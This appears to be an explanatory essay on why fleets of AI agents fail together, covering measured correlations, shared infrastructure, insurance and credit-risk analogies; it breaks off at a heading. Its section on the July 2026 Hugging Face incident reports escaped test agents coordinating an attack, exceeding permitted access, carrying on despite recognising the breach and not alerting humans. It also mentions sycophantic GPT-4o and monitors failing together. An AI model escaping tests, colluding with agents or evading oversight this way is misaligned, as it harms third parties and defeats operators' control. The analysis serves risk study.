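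In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) estimate the difference between independent and shared failures in monetary terms. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the August 2026 monograph gives only their own views. They simulated agents that handle customer operations and take twelve consequential steps in each episode of work. In 3% of episodes, a trigger raises the chance of a financially harmful step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable part of any loss from 85% to 25%, and makes each mistake reach two and a half times as far. The trigger represents hostile conditions, but Nagaraj and Lee treat an accident such as a bad update as the same kind of common shock.

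They then asked how large a financial buffer each agent would need at the 99% level, leaving out irreversible losses. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, smaller losses for some agents offset larger losses for others, so the buffer falls to $153 per agent, much closer to the expected loss of $59. If the 256 agents share one model, the buffer is $782 per agent, and the whole fleet needs about $200,000 instead of $39,000.

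Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative. They did not fit them to any real deployment, so the fivefold difference is not a forecast. They write that agents on a shared model earn no credit for diversification, but this is too strong even for their own simulation, where the buffer per agent still falls by about two thirds. The simulated agents are more likely to fail together when they share a model, but they do not always do so.

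The monograph also proves that a common shock sets a minimum for expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen percentage of the worst cases. In one example, a shock adds one unit of harm per agent in 3% of episodes, on top of ordinary harm that averages 0.15 units. In a very large fleet, shocks make up three in five of the worst 5% of episodes, so the average harm per agent in those episodes is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units, compared with 0.18 across all episodes. In simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents, the average for the worst 5% settled at 0.752.

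The percentage of days a buffer must cover can matter more than the size of the fleet. In the fleet of 10,000 with independent failures, a buffer that covers 99% of days must allow for 18 failures. The fleet with the common shock sometimes has 5,000 failures in a day, but a 99% buffer needs to allow for only 15, because ordinary days have slightly fewer failures and the shock falls outside the 99%. Averaged over the worst 1% of days, however, the fleet with the shock has about 265 failures a day, compared with 19 for the independent one.

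## How strongly do copies of the same model fail together?

The correlations in the previous section came from invented fleets. To measure the correlation for a real model, researchers can give it the same task several times and check how often the runs fail together, since each run is in effect a separate copy. The studies that have done this counted ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers and broken programs, but not destructive actions.

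### When randomness separates copies

Small differences between copies can grow over a long task. If one copy opens a different file first, or waits longer for a website to respond, it works from different information from then on. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists sources of variation that include the random choice of text, tool errors, timeouts, and limits on how often an agent may use a service.

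How often randomness makes two copies behave differently depends on the probability of failure in the situation they face. If it is 50%, two copies differ half the time, which is the maximum. If it is 99%, they differ only about 2% of the time, and nearly all copies fail. Copies also behave alike when the probability is close to zero, but nearly all of them succeed.

In a large group, these chance differences average out. If each of 10,000 copies has a 50% chance of failing in a given situation, between about 4,900 and 5,100 of them will fail 95% of the time.

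### Five runs at the same problem

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice website LeetCode. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two sets of instructions, and LeetCode's automatic judge marked the 15,840 programs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. If each run on every problem had an independent 70% chance of passing, a hypothetical figure, all five results would match on only about 17% of the problems.

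The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the pairwise correlation between repeated runs of one model on the same task. Its formula is the same as for a fleet, except that the failure probability varies between problems instead of between days. Zhou and colleagues excluded two models with inconsistent settings and found a median ICC of 0.74 among the other 14. ICCs ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo.

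An ICC is easier to interpret as the chance that a failure repeats. Let m be the average failure rate. If one run has failed on a problem, another run fails on it with probability

m + ICC × (1 − m).

If a model fails 30% of the time and has an ICC of 0.74, the chance that a second copy fails where the first did is 82%. When failures are rare, the failure rate m hardly matters, and the ICC is roughly this chance, averaged over all failures. In the Replit database case, it would be the chance that another instance in the same session would also have deleted the data.

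Zhou and colleagues found that, for the median model, even unlimited runs of the same problems would reduce the variance of a benchmark score by a factor of only 1.34. That factor is 1/ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation, and it is also the limit that the effective number of agents approaches as a fleet grows. However many copies of such a model attempt a problem, they are therefore worth at most about 1.34 independent attempts.

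These figures apply to one benchmark and one way of running the models. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely text, to 0.3 for most models. People often use higher settings, which would probably lower the ICC. The problems also tended to be either easy for a model or beyond its ability, which raises the ICC. LeetCode's time limits have the opposite effect, because two submissions of identical code can get different verdicts, making copies look less alike than they are.

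The ICC changed little between the two sets of instructions. But this does not show that copies with different instructions fail on the same problems, and two customers' agents are more like copies with different instructions than copies with the same ones. Angell and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, rewording alone can change the failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

A bigger uncertainty is whether reckless actions are as correlated across copies as coding errors are. Llama-3.1-8B answered one of the reworded requests harmfully about once in 700 attempts, so a second copy would almost certainly have answered it safely. If most reckless actions come from situations like that, their ICC is close to zero. If they come from situations that a model consistently misreads, their ICC could be higher than 0.74.

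### Agents that take many steps

Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICC for agents with web search, mostly with 64 runs per question. They used GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. On the two easier levels of GAIA, the ICC was 0.56 and 0.66 for GPT-4o, and 0.77 and 0.75 for GPT-5. On the hardest level, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models.

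Copies can often fail together even when the ICC is 0.30, because the ICC measures only the joint failure beyond what independent runs would produce. GPT-4o got 6.6% of the hardest questions right, so any run had a 93% chance of failing. When one run failed, another failed about 95% of the time.

GPT-5, the newer model, had the higher ICC at every level. Mustahsan and colleagues treat this as a gain in reliability and recommend publishing the ICC next to accuracy. I think it is less welcome for the operator of a large fleet, because GPT-5's failures, though fewer, are more likely to recur in every copy that gets the same question. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though. They also counted any run longer than 120 seconds as wrong and used another AI model as the judge, and both choices add variation between runs that doesn't come from the agent's decisions.

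In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues tested coding agents on four scientific tasks. They varied the agents' instructions, time limit, model size and other settings, and ran each of the 432 configurations five times on every task. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs submitted an answer before time ran out and others did not.

The study's main results do not include an ICC, but its completion rates allow a rough comparison with chance. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that every run of a task had the same independent chance of finishing:

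| Task | All five finished | Some finished | None finished | Some finished, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating galaxy redshifts | 55% | 40% | 5% | 74% |
| Astronomy questions | 82% | 18% | 0% | 21% |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 64% | 36% | 0.2% | 43% |
| Predicting RNA structure | 21% | 72% | 7% | 90% |

Runs of the same configuration clearly resembled each other on the galaxy task, but on the astronomy questions the failures to finish look almost random. The agents had between five and twenty minutes, so some of that randomness may come from which runs were slow. Still, I see no reason to expect a single ICC for a model, since it depends on the task and on what counts as failure.

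### From one task to a whole fleet

The ICC describes copies with the same task, but most copies in a fleet have different tasks. Let s be the probability that two randomly chosen instances face the same situation at the same time. (In the previous section, s was the average failure rate, which is m here.) Let v be the variance of the failure probability across situations.

Two instances in the same situation both fail with probability m² + v. Two instances in unrelated situations both fail with probability m². For a random pair, the chance that both fail is therefore

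s × (m² + v) + (1 − s) × m² = m² + s × v.

The excess over chance is s × v. Dividing it by m × (1 − m) turns it into a correlation, and v / [m × (1 − m)] is the ICC, so

correlation = s × ICC.

Suppose the fleet of 10,000 instances that averages ten failures a day has an ICC of 0.74. On a normal day, perhaps one pair in 10,000 faces the same situation. The correlation is then 0.00007, which raises the standard deviation of the daily count from 3.2 failures to 4.2, a difference an operator would be unlikely to notice.

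On another day, an event such as an outage puts 8,000 of the instances in the same situation. The probability that two randomly chosen instances are both in that situation is 0.8 × 0.8, so s is 0.64 and the correlation is 0.47. The expected number of failures is still ten, but the standard deviation is now about 218.

For example, suppose the model fails in only one situation in 740, and fails there 74% of the time. This gives the right average failure rate and ICC. On nearly all event days, the shared situation is harmless and about two of the other 2,000 instances fail. On one event day in 740, the shared situation is the bad one and about 5,900 instances fail.

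The formula assumes that the shared situation comes from the same mix as all the others. This is probably too optimistic, because an event that reaches thousands of users at once is likely to be unusual, and the model's training data may have included few like it. If one event in ten led to the bad situation, a day with an event would average nearly 600 failures instead of ten.

It also assumes that copies in the same situation do not influence each other, but they did so a great deal in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

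### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

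Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and the agents had escaped the test environment. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model and around 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

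The share of agents that failed depends heavily on which agents are counted. If the "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them took part in the attack, but nearly 60% of those that used the message board did. Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack varied little in whether they joined. METR looked at 533 such agents and found that over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

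Refusals were very rare. METR describes one agent that declined to take part at all and a few others that held back from particular steps. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the long transcripts and expects that some errors in that reading went unnoticed, so the small counts in particular could be wrong.

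The agents that failed had different tasks, but these all came from the same test, and some were impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Impossible tasks evidently pushed agents strongly towards cheating. But if OpenAI spread 20,000 or more agents evenly over the tasks, over 4,000 of them had a task that no model had solved, and most of those agents never reached the board.

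There is also good evidence that the agents shared a disposition. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded it for going out of bounds. Agents improvised message boards in May, and again at least twice within hours in July. The agent that founded the main board did not know about the earlier one. Separate agents would be unlikely to keep arriving at the same idea without some common tendency.

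A comparison between the two models suggests the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about a tenth of the board transcripts that METR received but only about a twentieth of the attackers, so its agents may have been less inclined to join. These figures are rough, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as when they arrived.

However, this disposition depended on context. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but it fits the other evidence that context can greatly change a model's behavior even when its weights stay the same.

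Communication best explains the timing. Early on 11 July, when about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Others reproduced and shared it, and participation passed 90% within hours. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found an interest in how the test was scored in 97 cases, and an assignment from another agent or an agreed division of labour in 25. These classifications, which METR did not check in detail, suggest that the agents were motivated by the test and got their target from the board.

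So there was more than one cause, and the figure of over 90% cannot be used as an ICC. It measures how agents behaved when hundreds of others were already attacking and sharing their results. Researchers would have to rerun the same agents without the board to find out what they would have done alone.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the incident in warning that near-identical agents "can fail as one". The outcome supports that warning, though the study itself is about wrong answers shared by different models. For a fleet of agents that cannot communicate, I would treat the incident as evidence that copies share bad tendencies, but not as an estimate of how many would act on them at once.

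### OpenAI's other agent incidents

The Hugging Face attack followed a series of smaller incidents, which OpenAI describes in the same technical report. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal service for distributing software packages, and by 26 May some had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. On 26 June, agents taking the same hacking test as those in the July attack obtained administrator access to that service. These failures were not independent, because the agents kept returning to one service, where they could use information that others had left. Training had also sometimes rewarded such improvised communication.

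Other known episodes from these months involved many agent actions but much less damage than the Hugging Face attack. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents also made nearly 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Another group requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times.

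One episode in OpenAI's technical report shows how the number of agents alone can cause harm. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service made it unavailable. A single agent's requests would probably have gone unnoticed.

The incidents that OpenAI chooses to publish are not a random sample. Outside researchers revealed the wiki incident, and OpenAI said it had not disclosed it because it was similar to others it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Leaving out similar incidents may be a reasonable way to decide what is news, but it removes the most informative evidence on correlated failure, which is repeated incidents of the same kind.

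OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting such incidents. A report would need to include how many agents faced the same situation and how many of them misbehaved to be useful for estimating correlation. We can't infer either number from a total of 17,000 posts, which could have come from a few dozen agents or from thousands.

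## What besides shared weights can make many agents fail at the same time?

Two agents from different developers have different weights, but they may run in the same company's data centres, read email through the same connector and act on the same news. A fault in any of these can affect both agents at once. Copies of one model usually have even more in common, including their instructions.

Some shared causes act within minutes. Others can go unnoticed for years, such as a weakness that several developers' models learned from similar training data. Many agents can then fail together when a situation that triggers the weakness reaches them at once.

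| Shared cause | How it reaches many agents | Typical speed | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and agent software | Every new session gets the same instructions and permissions | Minutes to hours | The company running the agents |
| Model updates | The provider changes the weights behind an existing name | Hours to days | The provider, if it kept the old version |
| Model retirement | Customers must switch by a deadline | Weeks to months | The provider |
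| Serving hardware and software | A fault alters or stops the output of many servers | Minutes to weeks | The provider or cloud company |
| Tools and protocols | Many agents receive the same faulty result | Minutes | The maintainer, plus everyone who installed a copy |
| Data and news | Many agents act on the same false or unusual information | Seconds to hours | The publisher, for the information only |
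| Training data and methods | Different models learn the same weakness | Years | Each developer, by retraining |
| Monitors and safety techniques | The same failures get past many checks | Immediate, once the situation arises | The operator or developer, if an alternative exists |

The speeds are rough estimates. Removing a cause also does not repair the damage. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) mentions the 2024 IT outage, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many machines had already crashed, and people had to repair them by hand.

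### Instructions and agent software

A system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of every conversation. The operator can change it without retraining the model, and every new session then starts with the new version. The software around the model controls which tools an agent can use and whether it must ask before deleting anything.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI publicly apologized and blamed a software update on the night of 7 July, which had accidentally restored old instructions. The instructions were not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so it gave extremist replies to users' extremist posts.

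The instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI did not say what share of users was affected, but the change applied to Grok's entire public account on X. The company says it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. It switched off the bot's replies that day, experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and removed them.

According to xAI, the change did not involve the underlying model, so testing new weights before release would not have caught it. The failure also depended on what users wrote, since an instruction to match the tone of a post is mostly harmless if the post is about football.

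OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggested that instructions can also protect a fleet. If a fleet depends on protective instructions, an update that accidentally drops them would make every agent more dangerous at once.

### New versions and retired models

Providers often change the weights behind a model name, so customers can get a different model without doing anything. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

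In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

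By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about four days. OpenAI did not say what share of users received it, but the share was probably large because the update went to the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time.

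A gradual release can limit how many people a bad update reaches, but only if someone notices the fault in time. OpenAI's small trial did not reveal this fault.

OpenAI could undo the update because it still had the old weights, but its users could not. Businesses that connect their own software to a model can often choose a fixed version, which protects them from unannounced changes until the provider retires that version. They then all have to switch by the same deadline, which they know in advance. Instructions written to suit the old model's behavior may not work well with the new one, so companies that wait until the last week to switch may run into problems at the same time.

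### Hardware and serving software

Servers that load the same weights can produce output of different quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025 without any change to the weights.

Starting on 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misdirected during this period.

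Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Agents make many requests in one task, so if 16% of requests had gone to the wrong server at random, an agent making twenty requests would have had a 97% chance of at least one bad answer. Because the errors clustered, fewer agents would have been affected, but each of them would have received many bad answers.

The other two bugs date from 25 August. A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. A separate change exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that prepares software for the chips. This fault sometimes made the servers exclude the most likely next word. Anthropic did not publish what share of requests either bug affected.

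Users' complaints were the main warning. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Between 2 and 12 September, Anthropic rolled back the two changes it had made on 25 August. It began correcting the routing on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September, six weeks after the bug first appeared.

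Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and the bugs of 25 August affected only one of them. This limited the damage, but the causes were harder to find because symptoms varied across platforms.

None of the three companies reported any destroyed data. Their cases show how a single change can reach a large share of users and how long a developer can take to notice. They can't be used to estimate how many agents would have done something destructive under the same conditions.

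### Tools, protocols and common inputs

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a uniform way to connect to tools and data. Agents read a description of each tool to learn what it does. A misleading description or wrong result goes into the context of every agent that uses the tool, whatever model the agent runs on. For example, if a popular database connector returned empty results during an outage, like the empty results in the Replit case, it could mislead agents running on many models.

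In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark had begun secretly copying agents' outgoing emails to an outside address. Fifteen earlier versions had worked properly. The connector disappeared from the public registry, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed. A flaw in the protocol itself could take even longer to fix, since the maintainers of many separate tools might all have to update their software.

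False news can make agents fail at the same time even if they have no software in common. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, but correcting the report could not cancel the trades that people and programs had already made. Researchers have since fed the same misinformation to groups of AI trading agents to see how they respond.

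Correct information can also lead many agents to act at the same time. For example, a tax deadline or the end of a month gives many of them similar work on the same day, which makes their failures more correlated.

### How insurers classify shared risks

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one event will trigger many claims. It can arise in three ways. The first is a single point of failure, a component such as a cloud service whose breakdown affects everyone who depends on it. The second is correlated exposure, in which many policyholders have the same weakness and meet the same trigger, even though no central component breaks down. The third is systemic interaction, in which the loss comes from agents' effects on one another, as when trading agents respond to each other's sales by selling more.

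Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers and risk modellers to prepare catastrophe scenarios that include single points of failure, supply-chain concentration and emergent failures among many agents. They warn of correlated losses because over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models.

The same provider can be the source of more than one kind of failure. If its service goes down, it is a single point of failure. If the service works normally but the model misjudges a common situation, the customers have a correlated exposure, and there is no outage to make them notice it. Restoring a component can end the first kind of failure, but the second may require a new model or new instructions for every customer. Stopping a harmful interaction may require interrupting the whole market or network, because each agent can be working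 as its owner intended.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable, such as failures of upstream model providers. That would protect the insurers but leave businesses to bear losses from causes they cannot reverse themselves.

*The AI resilience challenge* (Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, November 2026) distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that organisations rely on common providers, models or infrastructure. Correlation, which can occur without a common provider, means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture, decision logic or patterns of behaviour. According to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), such links may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different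 companies.

Shared training is an important source of this second kind of risk. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, using similar methods. If their models therefore misinterpret the same unusual situation, buying from two suppliers gives less protection than it appears to. The weakness is also slow to fix, because each developer has to discover it and retrain its own models.

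The report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. As Cueto describes them, the first contains limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover. The second contains risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once, which would fit the bad updates to GPT-4o and Grok fairly well. The third contains errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision pathways. The fourth contains systemic risks whose scale and causes people can hardly determine in advance. A risk can move between zones as controls and recovery improve, or as more companies adopt the technology.

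All this evidence comes from 50 interviews held from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost. The study also gives no probabilities for the four zones. It is therefore good evidence of what an insurer worries about, but not of whether correlation or concentration is the larger danger.

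Its practical advice, which does not depend on those missing figures, is that organisations should trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and limit what AI systems may do. They should also test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to an alternative or keep critical work going during a disruption. Switching supplier is the least certain of these, because the alternative may have the same weakness.

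### Safeguards that fail under the same conditions

Agents that make mistakes independently can still cause harm at the same time if they share a monitor. Suppose the agents in a fleet independently attempt 1,000 destructive actions a day, and an automatic monitor blocks 99% of them, so ten get through. If the monitor breaks down for a day, all 1,000 get through, although the agents have behaved no differently. A working monitor can also miss a whole class of failures, especially if it runs on the same model as the agents and misjudges the same situations.

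Engineers use several layers of safeguards to avoid relying on just one, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%. Between those extremes, if one case in 1,000 makes every layer fail, the combined failure rate is at least one in 1,000, which is ten million times the rate for independent layers.

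Dung and Mai wanted to know how far this problem affects alignment techniques, the methods that developers use to make AI systems behave as people intend. They examined seven:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and **AI feedback** uses another AI's ratings.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
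- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the result.
- **Representation engineering** alters the internal activity that a model associates with concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged which techniques each condition threatens:

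| Condition | Techniques at risk |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
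| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

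Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they also share the most failure modes. Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens the other two. Using all three might still help in practice, since a condition counts as a failure mode if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, even when failure is far from certain.

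Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because by the paper's analysis they share only the last condition. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though it is still an open question whether debate works in practice. They also say that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but this isn't quite supported by their discussion of the individual techniques, where they identify four for iterated amplification and only two for representation engineering.

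Two researchers made these judgements without measured failure rates, and their paper is about catastrophes caused by highly capable AI. Several of the conditions have little to do with recklessness, since an agent can delete the wrong database without faking good behaviour or colluding with anyone. The last condition is much more relevant, because an agent that learned caution in training may still fail to apply it in an unfamiliar situation. If six of the seven techniques have this weakness, rival developers' agents could well have it too.

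Adding a less reliable safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a better one if it fails in different situations from the existing safeguards. Suppose the first layer fails in 1% of dangerous situations. A second layer that fails in exactly the same situations adds nothing, even though it works 99% of the time. A cruder check that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, cuts the combined failure rate to 0.2%. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often favour techniques with different weaknesses over more reliable ones that share the same weaknesses.

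Their comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model, some of which should fail under quite different conditions. A backup can restore a deleted table whether the agent was badly trained, had bad instructions or ran on a faulty server, as long as the agent did not also have permission to delete the backup.

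## What did credit models before 2008 get wrong about joint default?

Long before anyone deployed an AI agent, banks had to estimate how often many borrowers would default (stop repaying their loans) at the same time, though each default was unlikely on its own. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies made these estimates with fairly simple statistical models. Partly because of the results, investors treated trillions of dollars of securities as almost riskless.

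### How risky mortgages became safe bonds

A bank that has made thousands of mortgage loans can sell them to a separate company, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. The home buyers' repayments go to the investors. The company divides the bonds into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, the mezzanine tranche comes next, and the senior tranche loses money only when the other two have nothing left. If the investors shared all losses equally instead, each bond would be about as risky as the average mortgage.

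*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. Each bond pays $1 if it survives and nothing if it defaults. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds survive, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time, and neither tranche is safer than a single bond.

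A senior tranche is therefore a bet that many loans will not default together. Before the crisis, this looked like a very good bet. About 60% of these products worldwide were rated triple-A, the top credit rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

### Vasicek's one-factor model

In *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace the standard approach to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it in the 1980s for a firm that hoped to help banks swap loans. His derivation circulated privately for years, and a full version appeared in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (2002).

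Each borrower i gets a number Xᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that describes how the borrower's finances turn out. The borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold. Let N(x) be the probability that such a draw is below x, and let N⁻¹ be the inverse of N. For a default probability of p, the threshold is N⁻¹(p), which is −1.645 when p is 5%.

To link the borrowers, Vasicek splits each number into a common part and a private part:

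Xᵢ = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ.

Y is the same for every borrower and might represent the state of the economy. Zᵢ is borrower i's own luck. The weights keep the standard deviation of Xᵢ at 1 and make the correlation between any two borrowers' numbers equal to ρ.

For a given Y, only private luck differs between borrowers, so they default independently, each with probability

p(Y) = N( [N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y] / √(1 − ρ) ).

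This default probability is the hidden failure probability θ of the fleet models, with a specific rule for how it varies. If p is 5% and ρ is 0.2, for example, 3.3% of loans default in a typical year (Y = 0), 20% when Y is −2 and 37% when Y is −3.

In a very large pool, private luck averages out and the share of loans that default is simply p(Y). The share exceeds x whenever Y is bad enough, which gives the large-pool formula:

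P(share in default > x) = N( [N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x)] / √ρ ).

Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default, and a senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. N⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842. With ρ at 0.05, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.820) / 0.2236 = −3.69, so the tranche's chance of losing money is N(−3.69), which is about 0.011%, or one in 9,000. With ρ at 0.2, the expression is (−1.645 + 0.753) / 0.4472 = −1.99, and the chance is 2.3%. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.2 therefore makes the senior tranche about 200 times as likely to lose money, although each loan still has a 5% chance of default.

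These values of ρ measure the correlation between borrowers' finances. The pairwise correlation between their defaults, which corresponds to the correlation between agents' failures, is only about 0.012 in the first case and 0.058 in the second. Few analysts could confidently distinguish those two values from a handful of years with low default rates.

Vasicek warned that the losses do not follow a bell curve. For a large portfolio with a default probability of 1% and a ρ of 0.4, a lender who accepts a one in 1,000 chance of ruin needs enough capital to survive the default of about 31% of the loans. Under a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the figure would be about 10%.

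### Li's Gaussian copula

Vasicek's model covers a single period and ignores when in that period a borrower defaults. David Li, who had trained as an actuary, removed this limit with a method actuaries already used for married couples. The death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, so a pension that pays until both are dead costs less than it would if the deaths were independent. Actuaries modeled this dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one.

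Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, applied the same idea to borrowers, with default in place of death. His procedure runs as follows:

1. For each borrower, estimate Fᵢ(t), the probability of default by time t, from the market prices of its bonds.
2. Draw one bell-curve number Xᵢ for each borrower, with chosen correlations between them.
3. Convert each number to a percentile, N(Xᵢ).
4. Find the time at which Fᵢ reaches that percentile. This is the borrower's simulated default time, Tᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(N(Xᵢ)).
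5. Repeat many thousands of times and count how often defaults coincide.

All the dependence between borrowers comes from the second step. The method is called a Gaussian copula because the correlated numbers follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. It gives the same answers as Vasicek's model when there is a single period, all borrowers have the same default probability, and all pairs of borrowers have the same correlation.

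In one example, Li priced a contract that pays $1 if any of five borrowers defaults within two years. It was worth 58 cents if the borrowers were independent and 16 cents if they were perfectly correlated. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one default, as it does for failures in a fleet of agent copies.

Li also showed that default correlation depends on the length of the period. With ρ at 0.1, the correlation between two borrowers' defaults was 0.021 over six months and 0.038 over a year. A correlation between agents' failures likewise means little without the length of the period it covers.

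### Tail dependence

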